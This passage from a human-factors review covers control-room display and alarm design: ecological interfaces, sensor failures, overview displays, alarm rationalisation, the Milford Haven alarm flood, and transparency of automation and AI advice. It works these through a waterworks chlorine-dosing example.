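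If each weighing can be off by 0.5 kilograms, the gap takes 67 minutes to stand out, which leaves the operator 23 minutes before the deadline. If each can be off by 1 kilogram, it takes 133 minutes, and by then the bad water has been leaving the contact tank for 13 minutes. A waterworks with a coarse scale would get no useful warning from the second bar, even if it drew the graphic perfectly, and would have to rely on the analyser.

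### Ecological interface design

In 1992, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out ecological interface design, a general method for designing displays that show the actual state of a system. The designer draws the physical relationships found in a work domain analysis as shapes, so that an operator can see when a relationship no longer holds. Such displays should help most with problems that have no written procedure, when operators have to reason from how the plant works.

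The Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates the idea with a tank. The display draws the level as a bar, and a line joins the flow in to the flow out. Conservation of mass connects all three quantities:

rate of change of level = (flow in − flow out) ÷ surface area

If the contact tank has a surface of 200 square metres, takes in 500 cubic metres an hour and releases 400, its level must rise by (500 − 400) ÷ 200 = 0.5 metres an hour. The line slopes whenever the level should be changing, and a steeper slope means a faster change. Designers call this an emergent feature because it shows a relationship that no single reading shows.

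Much of the early evidence for the method came from students using simplified simulations. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports the strongest test in a nuclear setting. Catherine Burns, one of the researchers, had earlier studied ecological displays for a simulated fossil-fuel plant with university students, focusing on how to arrange and navigate the displays. The 2008 study used Halden's full-scope simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor and six licensed crews from the plant that the simulator copied.

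Every crew used three sets of displays. The traditional set reproduced the plant's wall panels on computer screens. The advanced set kept the panels' layout and added small trend plots and some graphics. The ecological set covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the six turbine operators. Operators could solve the problem with plant procedures in three of the six scenarios, but not in the other three. A process expert scored the operators on actions that experts had defined in advance as the best response, with separate scores for the periods before and after the first alarm.

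Lau and colleagues found a clear advantage for the ecological displays only when operators had to detect, before the first alarm sounded, a fault that no procedure covered. After the researchers adjusted for workload, the interaction between display, type of scenario and phase was statistically significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variance in scores. Averaged over all situations, the type of display made no reliable difference (p = 0.41).

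The ecological displays' one advantage appeared where the theory predicts it, and it matches the waterworks operator's problem. But the researchers had also expected these displays to help operators deal with such faults after the alarm, and the displays did not. Six operators is a small sample for such a complicated comparison, and the expert who scored them watched them work and could presumably see which displays they had. The study may also have hidden a larger benefit, because the operators had about seven hours of training during the experiment, compared with years of practice on the panels that the traditional displays copied.

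### When a sensor behind the shape fails

The equation for the tank links three quantities, so a designer can save money by measuring two of them and calculating the third, but this removes a cross-check. Suppose the real flows are both 500 cubic metres an hour, but the level sensor drifts upwards by 0.1 metres an hour. If the display calculates the flow in, it gets 500 + 200 × 0.1 = 520. The screen then shows a rising level and a slightly larger flow in than out, which is consistent but false. If all three quantities have their own sensors, the screen shows equal flows and a rising level. These readings contradict one another, which gives the operator a reason to suspect a sensor.

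Reising and Sanderson tested the effect of missing sensors with four groups of 11 college students who ran a simulated pasteuriser. Each group used an ecological display or a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, with a full or minimal set of sensors. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, students with the ecological display and the full set diagnosed faults best, and those with the ecological display and the minimal set did worst. Only the best group diagnosed more than half of the faults correctly. A project that adopts an ecological display therefore needs to budget for the sensors that support it, because without them operators may diagnose faults less accurately than they would with a conventional diagram.

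Even with a full set of sensors, a display that combines too many of them into one figure can become hard to read when a single sensor fails. Moray and colleagues tested a graphic that drew a nuclear plant's steam cycle as a single curve through readings from 35 sensors. Undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators all detected and diagnosed faults better with it than with ordinary gauges. But when one sensor failed, the curve became so distorted that it was very hard to interpret, even though the plant was normal. On the gauges, the same failure would have spoiled only one of the 35 readings.

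St-Cyr found a milder version of the problem in a simulation of heated water tanks, with 20 students. Random noise in some sensors worsened performance for students whose display included emergent features but had no measurable effect on those with a plain diagram.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not advise plants against graphical displays, since other research shows that they help operators with unexpected events. It asks designers to work out what each important sensor failure would look like on the screen, and whether operators could mistake it for a fault in the plant, or mistake a real fault for a bad sensor. It also acknowledges that most of the experiments used students and very simple systems. The document appeared in December 2025, but the experiments on graphical displays it reviews date mainly from the 1990s and 2000s, and its guidance has been part of the commission's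 design guidelines since 2020. Until someone tests sensor failures on ecological displays with professional crews, it seems prudent to provide a page of plain readings behind every combined shape, and to break the shape visibly where a sensor has failed.

### Overview displays and colour

An overview display summarises everything an operator is responsible for and stays visible while the operator works on a detail elsewhere. After the Three Mile Island accident, US regulators required nuclear plants to install one for the main safety readings. Overview displays are meant to prevent tunnel vision, in which an operator absorbed in one fault misses a second.

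*Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) describes a full version at an ethylene plant that NOVA Chemicals opened in Alberta in 2000. The console has eight screens. The upper four always show the state of the whole area, a summary of alarms and the trends of key variables. The lower four show a process unit, a more detailed view of part of it, and the controls for a single valve or pump, all at the same time. Selecting any item brings up its recent history beside its controls. The waterworks would need only a much smaller overview, which could show the chlorine bars, the level in the water tower with its moving mark, the chlorine at the outlet and the position of the outlet valve.

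Colour is easily overused on operator displays. On the traditional screens at NOVA's older plants, tag names were green, setpoints white, measured values cyan and valve outputs yellow. Valves changed between yellow, green and blue according to their control mode. Values in alarm turned red, but the red stood out less because the other colours were on the screen all day. The designers of the new interface reserved colour for abnormal conditions, so any coloured item showed that something needed attention. Designers still have to add a shape or a word to each colour, because some operators are colour-blind.

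Control rooms that buy their software piece by piece can easily end up using colour inconsistently. Goodwin and colleagues examined 49 interfaces from the Australian operators' training scenarios and counted at least 15 contrasting colours for highlighting data and five background colours. They recommend one standard background across the main tools, consistent meanings for colours and no purely decorative colour. They suggest that the inconsistency may strain operators' memory and contribute to the frequent switching between windows, but they cannot establish this from their data.

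### Simulator tests of overview displays

NOVA Chemicals tested its interface in 2004 with 21 professional operators who volunteered. Eleven worked at the new plant and used the new interface. The other ten worked at an older ethylene plant on the same site and used a traditional interface with one window per screen. The two groups handled matching faults, based on past incidents, each on a high-fidelity simulator of its own plant.

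| | Traditional interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the first alarm | 10.0% | 47.7% |
| Solved | 70.0% | 95.5% |
| Average time to complete | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

Errington and colleagues gave each operator nine scenarios but show times for only four, without explaining the choice. The percentages also fit four scenarios per operator exactly. If they are based on four, the traditional group detected 4 of 40 faults early and solved 28, and the other group detected 21 of 44 early and solved 42. The paper reports p < 0.001 for the difference in time, but the test statistic, F(1, 19) = 11.689, corresponds to about 0.003, which is still strong evidence that the two groups differed.

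It is harder to say why the groups differed, because they worked at different plants, one about 20 years newer than the other, and operators used the interface they already knew instead of being randomly assigned one. Chemical Processing describes the groups as equally skilled, and the researchers tested the operators' knowledge of their plants and recorded their experience. A difference in skill is therefore less likely, but differences in training, plant behaviour or the difficulty of the matched faults could still have contributed. The new interface also combined an overview, built-in trends, restrained colour and easier navigation, so the study cannot show which of these helped.

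The sponsors also had an interest in the result. NOVA Chemicals paid for the study together with the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group led by the control-system maker Honeywell that had developed this style of interface. The consortium estimated from past incidents, not from the plant's accounts, that the interface could save a plant about $800,000 a year. The gap in early detection is large enough that the interface probably explains some of it, but managers of other plants should not expect the same figures.

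A smaller test, in Idaho in August 2017, compared displays using a single crew. Three operators started up a simulated nuclear plant turbine, first from the existing analogue panels, then with digital controls on two screens, and finally with the same controls plus an overview on a third screen. The startup took 42 minutes 49 seconds with the analogue panels, 38 minutes 24 seconds with the digital controls, and 34 minutes 44 seconds with the overview added. The crew had more practice each time, however, so the last improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the overview. Measures of workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the three versions.

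The Idaho crew still preferred the analogue panels, and the researchers suspected that familiarity was the reason. Some operators at NOVA were also reluctant at first, but after the new plant started up, operators said they would not go back to the older design. Operators' preferences after a day's trial may therefore mostly reflect which display they already know.

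## Alarms that state the consequence and the time left to act

Even with a good overview display, operators learn of many faults from an alarm. In the NOVA Chemicals test, operators with the new interface noticed about half of the faults before the first alarm. If that alarm shows only a tag number and the word "LOW", the operator has to work out what will happen and how soon.

### Deciding which alarms to keep

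Alarm rationalisation is a review in which a team decides which alarms a plant needs and records the reason for each. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for existing plants from a group within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. A full review goes roughly as follows:

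1. The company writes an alarm philosophy, a document that sets out what counts as an alarm, how to assign priorities and who looks after the system.
2. A team from several disciplines collects the candidates. On a new plant they come from hazard studies and design drawings. An old plant already has a database of alarms, often with no clear record of why they exist.
3. The team asks what the operator would do on hearing each alarm. If the answer is "nothing", the signal is not an alarm.
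4. For each remaining alarm, the team records the cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the operator's action and the time available.
5. The team sets a priority from the severity of the consequence and the time before it occurs.
6. The team applies the proposed settings to the past month's or year's alarms to estimate the improvement, then puts the changes through the plant's approval procedure.

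An alarm that passes every other test can still be unsuitable if it leaves operators too little time to respond. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, expects operators to be able to complete their response before the plant's condition escalates (*Why is alarm management an issue?*). For high-priority alarms, Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* recommends comparing the time available with the time needed to detect the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and act. If an alarm gives five minutes' notice and the valve takes ten to close, the team has to trigger the alarm earlier or let an interlock close the valve.

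Signals that need no action from the operator can go elsewhere. For example, a message that the chlorine drum is a third full could go to whoever orders chlorine. But a team that applies this rule mechanically can remove too much. In *Operator performance advances enable safer operations*, Lee and Olsen (2025), who work for a control-room design firm and a control-system supplier, argue that an operator who receives 20 alarms and takes two actions has received 18 too many. Some of those 18 may be cross-checks. If the drum's weight and the chlorine analyser both indicate a failing pump, the operator needs only one alarm but should still be able to see both readings. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that companies may have to cut their alarms to about a tenth and struggle to do so without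 reducing situation awareness.

### Current editions and benchmarks

*Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA) usually called ISA-18.2, is one of the two main documents in the field. It treats alarm management as a cycle that runs from philosophy through rationalisation and design to operation, monitoring and audit. The 2016 edition is still current, although ISA's committee has started revising it. An international standard, IEC 62682, was developed from ISA-18.2.

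The other is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Its fourth edition includes a rationalisation procedure, methods for setting alarm priority from severity and time to consequence, and a section on showing the operator's response on screen.

The IChemE Safety Centre compiled the following benchmarks from ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. Plants that follow EEMUA 191 should check the EEMUA figures against the fourth edition.

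| Measure, for each operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes in steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, active for a day or so | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Large departures from this |

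An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target for steady running allows 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift, on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the process respond. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an incident at Esso in which investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one shift, or about 12 a minute.

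A 12-hour shift with 72 alarms in the last ten minutes and none before would meet the steady-running target exactly, so plants need the peak figures as well as the average. The benchmarks suit large plants with central control rooms, and IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller ones to adjust them. At the waterworks, 72 alarms a night would probably mean something was badly wrong with the alarm system. A plant could also meet all these measures with alarms that read only "LOW", because none of the measures covers wording.

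### Rewriting a waterworks alarm

Suppose the waterworks calculates the flow of chlorine from the drum's falling weight, and a shortfall produces the alarm "FI-204 LOW". The operator has to remember that FI-204 is the chlorine flow, that low chlorine makes the water unsafe and that the water spends two hours in the contact tank. After rationalisation, the alarm has this record:

| Entry | Low chlorine flow |
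|---|---|
| Trigger | The drum has lost 0.45 kilograms less than the pump's command implies |
| Likely causes | Failing pump, air in the line, nearly empty drum |
| Consequence | Poorly disinfected water reaches up to 80,000 people |
| Action | Start the standby pump; test the water by hand; close the outlet if the test confirms a low dose |
| Time available | Start the test within 95 minutes of the fault |
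| Priority | High |

The message on the alarm list can be much shorter: "Chlorine dose too low since about 02:00. Unsafe water enters town supply at 04:00. Start hand test by 03:35." The rest of the record can open beside it when the operator selects the alarm.

The deadline in the message comes from a subtraction. Assume that the waterworks now lets the night operator close the outlet without the duty manager, provided that a hand test first confirms the low dose. The test takes 15 minutes and closing the outlet takes 10:

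latest start = time until harm − time to confirm − time to isolate = 120 − 15 − 10 = 95 minutes after the fault

With the faulty pump, the gap between the drum's expected and actual weight grows by 0.9 kilograms an hour, so it reaches the 0.45-kilogram trigger after 30 minutes. The alarm sounds at 02:30, leaving 65 of the 95 minutes of slack. A trigger at 0.9 kilograms would cause fewer false alarms but would not sound until 03:00, leaving 35 minutes.

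The countdown has to start from the time of the fault. If the software counted 95 minutes from the alarm at 02:30, it would show a deadline of 04:05, five minutes after the first bad water had left the tank. It can avoid this by dividing the gap in weight by the hourly shortfall (0.45 ÷ 0.9 = half an hour), which places the fault at about 02:00. This works only if the shortfall has been steady, so the message includes the word "about".

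The 120 minutes can change too. At 750 cubic metres an hour, water would cross the 1,000-cubic-metre tank in 80 minutes, and the operator would have to start by minute 55. If the fastest water takes only an hour at the normal flow, the latest start is minute 35, and an alarm at minute 30 leaves five minutes. The designers would then do better to trigger the alarm from the analyser just after the pump, which could detect the fault at minute 5. In any case, the software should recalculate the deadline from the current flow instead of showing a fixed one.

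### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire, and staff shut down most of the affected plant during the morning but kept one large unit, the catalytic cracker, running. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the storm first disturbed the plant. The fires burned until the evening of 26 July.

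HSE found that the excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective. According to its full 1997 investigation report, there were 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. The two operators had, on average, less than two and a half seconds for each, even if they did nothing else.

Besides the alarms, the failures HSE lists include poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, screens without an overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A shorter alarm list would not have freed the valve, but it might have given the operators time to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving. Operators at Texas City missed the same clue 11 years later. IChemE concludes, among other lessons, that every alarm should have a documented response and that the total should not exceed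 what one operator can monitor.

Alarm floods also make it harder to learn from an incident. Bullemer and Reising (2015), in *Managing Human Reliability*, describe how a team led by Honeywell visited five plants in North America and Europe in 1993 and 1994 and interviewed staff about abnormal situations. The alarm logs of the time could not handle floods, so investigators often lacked the information they needed.

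### Suppression and grouping

Rationalisation removes alarms that are never useful, but a plant also has alarms that are useful only some of the time. Suppression keeps an active alarm from reaching the operator. The control system may do this by rule, or the operator may "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time. Grouping combines several alarms into one. All of these methods can prevent alarm floods but can also hide a real event.

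A suppression rule can hide a real hazard if its triggering condition is badly chosen. The waterworks might suppress the low-chlorine alarm whenever the main dosing pump is off, since a stopped pump delivers no chlorine. If the operator stops that pump to switch to the standby and the standby fails to start, the water gets no chlorine, and the rule silences the alarm that would have revealed the problem. A safer rule would suppress the alarm only when instruments show that no water is flowing.

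Shelving carries a different risk, because the fault may begin just after the operator shelves the alarm. If the waterworks limits shelving to 60 minutes, the low-chlorine alarm would appear at minute 60 in the worst case, leaving 35 minutes of slack. An eight-hour limit could keep it hidden until long after the water had reached the town. Each alarm therefore needs a shelving limit based on its own deadline, and the display should keep a list of shelved alarms in view for the next shift.

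Grouping alarms can let an old fault mask a new one. Suppose a single "dosing fault" alarm covers the drum level, the pump and the gas detector in the pump room. If the drum level is already low, the group alarm is already lit, and a pump failure may change nothing on the screen. The group alarm should sound again for each new fault and list its members. Alarms that require conflicting actions should not share a group. For example, a failing pump may require someone to go into the pump room, but a chlorine leak requires everyone to stay out.

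### Simulator studies of alarms

Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* reports an experiment with 11 working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. On a high-fidelity simulator, each operator dealt with four versions of the same emergency, the loss of a refrigeration compressor. In each version, a valve the operator had closed stayed open while the display showed it as closed, and the operator had to discover the fault. The valve differed each time, and the researchers randomised the order of the scenarios.

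The researchers gave operators either about 250 alarms or about five that the system selected according to the state of the plant. Operators also worked either with or without upset automation, a program that moves the plant to a safe holding state and cuts the operator's control moves from about 120 to about eight.

Upset automation and cutting the alarms from 250 to five both reduced the workload that operators reported. Upset automation also reduced flaring, the burning of excess gas, but cutting the alarms made almost no difference to it. The researchers totalled the flaring from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve, so the total should probably have fallen if fewer alarms had helped operators find the valve much sooner. The article concludes that both techniques improve performance, but cutting the alarms improved only perceived workload.

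The experiment may have underestimated the benefit of fewer alarms because the operators knew beforehand that a valve would fail, so they were already looking for a fault that a flood of alarms might otherwise have hidden. With only 11 operators, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) studied 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. After an hour's training, each participant handled three faults. The first of four groups had alarms without priorities and procedures on paper. The second also had paper procedures, but its alarms were coloured by priority. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both of these and advice from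 an AI system.

The group without priorities reacted more slowly than the others, acknowledged more alarms and sometimes began with the wrong procedure. Only the comparison with the second group isolates the effect of priorities, because the remaining groups also had other help. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, but none did, even those with priorities.

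Neither experiment tested alarm text that states the consequence. The ethylene study changed the number of alarms, and the formaldehyde study changed their priorities and the accompanying procedures. The case for naming the consequence therefore rests on reasoning about what operators need to know, and these results cannot show that "unsafe water enters town supply" works better than "LOW". Amazu and colleagues did observe that participants who were unsure what their actions would lead to often abandoned the recommended steps, sometimes for incorrect ones. This suggests that explaining consequences could help, but they did not compare participants with and without such explanations.

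### Whether longer messages slow or dull operators

Whether operators have time to read sentences in an emergency depends on how many alarms there are and how soon they must act. The waterworks message has 19 words, which take about five seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That hardly matters when the operator has 65 minutes to act. Five such messages would take about 24 seconds, but 250 would take about 20 minutes, so consequence text makes sense only after a plant has reduced its number of alarms. Some alarms need a faster response. For a chlorine leak, "Leave pump room" is better than an explanation.

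Leaving out the consequence and the deadline can also delay operators. Bullemer and Reising describe visits in which operators told the visiting team that, during an upset, they had no time to think about what steps to take or to search for the right display. A short tag is quick to read, but the operator may spend much longer finding out what it means. Designers can make the longer messages quicker to read by putting the consequence and the deadline in the same place in each one.

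Repeated false alarms are the more serious worry. If a faulty scale triggers the waterworks alarm every night, the operator will read 365 warnings of unsafe water in a year when the water was always safe. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who receive too many irrelevant alarms stop believing them and habitually ignore them. A dramatic message might lose its effect faster than a plain one, though neither simulator study measured this. It seems sensible to reserve consequence text for the few high-priority alarms and to fix any that are repeatedly false.

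A confidently worded message can also be wrong. The drum's scale may have failed while the pump is working, and closing the outlet would then start to empty the town's water tower needlessly. The message therefore includes an instruction to do a hand test before closing anything. The 15 minutes for that test have to stay in the calculation, even when they make the deadline uncomfortably early.

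## Showing what automation and AI advice are doing

Alarms indicate the state of the plant, but automation makes many of the changes that occur between alarms. Operators who cannot see what the automation is doing may mistake its effects for the plant's own behaviour, or work against it. Automation transparency is the extent to which a display shows what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

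### Hidden automation in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The model's larger engines sat further forward and higher than on earlier 737s, which made the plane more prone to climb too steeply and stall. Boeing so added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down whenever a sensor reported too steep an angle. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS in both crashes. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes how Boeing wrongly presumed MCAS to be fail-safe and left it out of the crew manual and transition training. The pilots had no way to work out what it was doing or why.

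Skraaning and colleagues warn that a display revealing all automation would almost certainly overload operators. Drivers would also gain little from watching a car's electronic stability control, which silently corrects a loss of grip. The harm table suggests that a display has to show an automatic function if somebody must step in when it fails. By that standard, the display should have shown MCAS, because the pilots were the only safeguard against a false activation.

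### Six things to show

Suppose the waterworks installs an AI program that adjusts the chlorine dose to the quality of the river water. Heavy rain is washing mud into the river, which then needs more chlorine. The sensor that measures cloudiness has been stuck since before the rain, so the program lowers the dose instead. The display could show the operator six things:

| What to show | Dosing screen at 01:00 |
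|---|---|
| Mode and current action | Automatic: lowering the dose from 2 to 1.5 milligrams a litre |
| Reason | Clear river water uses up less chlorine |
| Data used | Cloudiness reading, unchanged since 19:00 |
| Next step | Lower the dose to 1.2 at 01:30 |
| Limits of competence | Today's rainfall is 60 mm; the most in the training data was 35 mm |
| How to take over | "Manual" restores a dose of 2 and holds it there |

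The action looks sensible if the operator sees only the reason. The next two facts show the problem, because real river water never stays exactly the same for six hours, and the program has never run on a day this wet. The next step shows that the operator has half an hour before the dose drops again. The last row has to state what the plant will do after the operator takes over, which a button marked only "Stop" would not.

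Limits of competence are the hardest to fill in, because developers know which conditions they tested but not every condition in which the program will fail. Comparing today's inputs with the range in the training data is a workable substitute. It would miss failures inside that range, and it can only check variables that were recorded, so it couldn't detect unusual rainfall if nobody had recorded rainfall.

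The best-known scheme for choosing such information is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* lists its three levels:

1. the automation's goals, intentions and proposed actions
2. the reasoning behind them
3. the projected outcomes, and how uncertain they are

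These levels resemble Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, applied to the automation instead of the plant. On the dosing screen, the action and the next step belong to level 1, and the reason and the data to level 2. For level 3, the screen would need a forecast, such as the chlorine concentration expected at the outlet in two hours. The instructions for taking over do not clearly fit any of the levels, so designers who use the model as a checklist should add them.

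Adding levels of the model to a display does not reliably improve performance. Skraaning and colleagues found that the model's developers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different interfaces, which makes the experiments hard to compare. Task performance only sometimes rose with the level, and effects on situation awareness were few and weak.

### Three experiments with nuclear crews

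Most transparency research uses students or other lay participants. An important exception is *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews on full-scope nuclear simulators.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) explain the usual types of automation that run individual parts of a plant. Interlocks block actions that would be unsafe at that moment. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep values within operating bounds, and protections keep them within safety bounds. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order. A plant may have many of these devices, and their activity is easy to miss on an ordinary display.

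In the transparent versions, the displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and the crews had extra displays for following controllers and programs in detail. The system also announced what the automation was doing. In the second experiment, some crews heard no spoken messages, some heard which equipment had failed, and some also heard why.

The third experiment, in 2009, used automation that carried out procedures for the whole plant. It took the reactor from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring, while the operators watched and stepped in when something failed. In the transparent condition, two additional displays showed which part of the sequence was running, any alerts, the actions to come and the actions already taken, whereas operators without these displays had to infer the automation's progress from the plant's readings.

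The effects of adding transparency appear in a review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*:

| Measure | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
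| Verifying information | Better | Worse |
| Reaching the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first, better in the second | No difference |

In the second experiment, operators rated their own situation awareness higher on a questionnaire only when the messages gave the cause of a failure as well as naming the equipment. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness. The faster responses and better detection are firmer evidence.

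### Why the third experiment may have failed

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow both the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention. This fits the drop in detection, since an operator reading a list of completed steps is not looking at the plant.

Between the experiments, the automation became more independent, and the main information about it also moved from beside the components to separate screens. Putting the automation's current step on the ordinary plant displays might have preserved the benefit, but the third experiment did not test that version.

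The operators were also new to automation that controlled the whole plant, according to Jamieson and Skraaning, whereas all plant operators are trained on controllers and interlocks. The 2009 experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity, which makes any single effect harder to isolate.

Another possibility is that the crews needed little help. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for moments when operators had lost track of events, picked out 17 probable cases for experts to examine, and concluded that high automation had not reduced performance as expected. If the crews were already following the plant well, transparency could add little. This could explain why it didn't help, but not why detection got worse.

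Skraaning and Jamieson themselves advise caution about extending the principle to agent-like automation. For the waterworks, it is safer to show the dosing program's action beside the pump it controls, on the screen that already has the chlorine bars, and to let operators open the full history with one selection.

### Later reviews and experiments

Across the 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency helped most clearly when people had to accept or reject a proposal. In several of those studies, more transparency helped participants accept more good proposals and reject more bad ones without increasing their workload. The results for supervising automation were moderately positive, apart from the third nuclear experiment. The evidence was unclear for people who only monitored. Participants in 12 of the 17 studies were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged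 from 10 to 176.

A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues supports the positive trend. It found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, according to Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles in which high transparency improved every outcome measured, including accuracy, speed and workload. Bond's results, from a fishing task with autonomous systems, were much less favourable. Performance and situation awareness stayed the same as transparency rose from low to high, while participants became overwhelmed.

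Letting people choose how much to see might reduce overload. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using a simulated task of controlling uncrewed vehicles. More transparency made participants more accurate, but choosing the level brought no further gain over a fixed setting. This matters for designs like the one in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, which uses separate layers of labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of what a ship's AI is doing. Layers can reduce clutter, but the information operators need to catch an error should probably stay on the screen whether or not they ask for it.

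Pharmer and colleagues also studied ship navigation, using an online simulation in which students steered a ship to avoid collisions. A decision aid called Caskade recommended a turn, and in the first experiment it was right in 28 of the 32 cases where a turn was needed. Students had learned a rule of the road that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship, and in an earlier study they had often rejected Caskade's advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues changed the program to account for the rule and told 72 students beforehand that it did. When turning left was correct, students now followed the advice 61% of the time, up from 48%. When Caskade was wrong, they followed it 68% of the time, down from 85%.

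That is the ideal pattern, with people accepting more good advice and less bad advice. But the comparison is between two separate studies, which differed in the program as well as the explanation. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations.

### When an explanation helps to find an error

An explanation can make operators more accurate overall while making them worse at catching mistakes. Suppose that an AI gives the waterworks 100 recommendations, of which 85 are right:

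| | Right advice accepted (of 85) | Wrong advice rejected (of 15) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 7 | 77 |
| Explanation the operator can check | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 84 | 1 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 77 to 85 because most of the advice is right. But the operator now accepts 14 wrong recommendations instead of 8, one of which could send unsafe water to the town. Both explanations would look like improvements in a test that reported only overall accuracy. Buyers of AI systems should therefore ask for separate results on right and wrong advice.

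Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency can increase people's bias towards agreeing with advice. In one experiment reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, airline pilots checked a planner's proposed diversions less when its display was more transparent. The pilots may have checked less because the display already gave them the information they needed, or they may have found the plan more convincing.

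An explanation seems most likely to reveal an error if it refers to something the operator can compare with independent evidence. The operator can check "Dose lowered because the river is clear" if the display shows the cloudiness reading and its age beside it, and can also look at a jar of river water. "Dose lowered because the model predicts low chlorine demand" only repeats the recommendation in technical language, so the operator has nothing to check. Explanations also do little for an operator who has no time to check them or no independent source.

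How an AI model works limits how accurately a display can explain its recommendations. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish models that people can follow directly from opaque ones that need an explanation afterwards, often from a simplified copy of the model. People can follow a dosing rule with three inputs, so the screen can show the actual calculation. A large neural network is opaque, and the factor given in its explanation may not be what drove the recommendation. Developers originally designed many of these explanation methods for their own use in inspecting models, not for operators. When an explanation is only an approximation, the display should label it as one and show the raw readings more prominently.

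### Showing how likely a warning is to be right

Suppose that a second AI program tests the river water for contamination every hour. Contamination is present in 1% of hours. The program catches 95% of those cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of clean hours. In 10,000 hours:

- 100 hours are contaminated, and the program warns in 95 of them
- 9,900 hours are clean, and the program warns in 495 of them

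share of warnings that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The program is right in 9,500 of the 10,000 hours, so the supplier can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. Yet five out of six warnings are false because clean hours are so much more common.

A bare alarm might read "CONTAMINATION DETECTED". An operator who believes it and closes the outlet every time will cut off the town's supply needlessly 495 times, starting the four-hour countdown on the water tower with each closure. An operator who has learned to ignore it will miss the 95 real cases. Adding "95% confidence" to the alarm would make needless closures more likely.

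A better message would be "Possible contamination. About 1 in 6 of these warnings is right. Test a sample now." The figure explains why the operator should test before closing the outlet. It must appear with the instruction, because an operator who sees only "16%" could take it as permission to do nothing. Acting on a warning is worthwhile when ignoring a real case would do more than 495 ÷ 95 ≈ 5.2 times as much harm as acting on a false one. A 15-minute test easily meets that standard when skipping it may leave 80,000 people with contaminated water.

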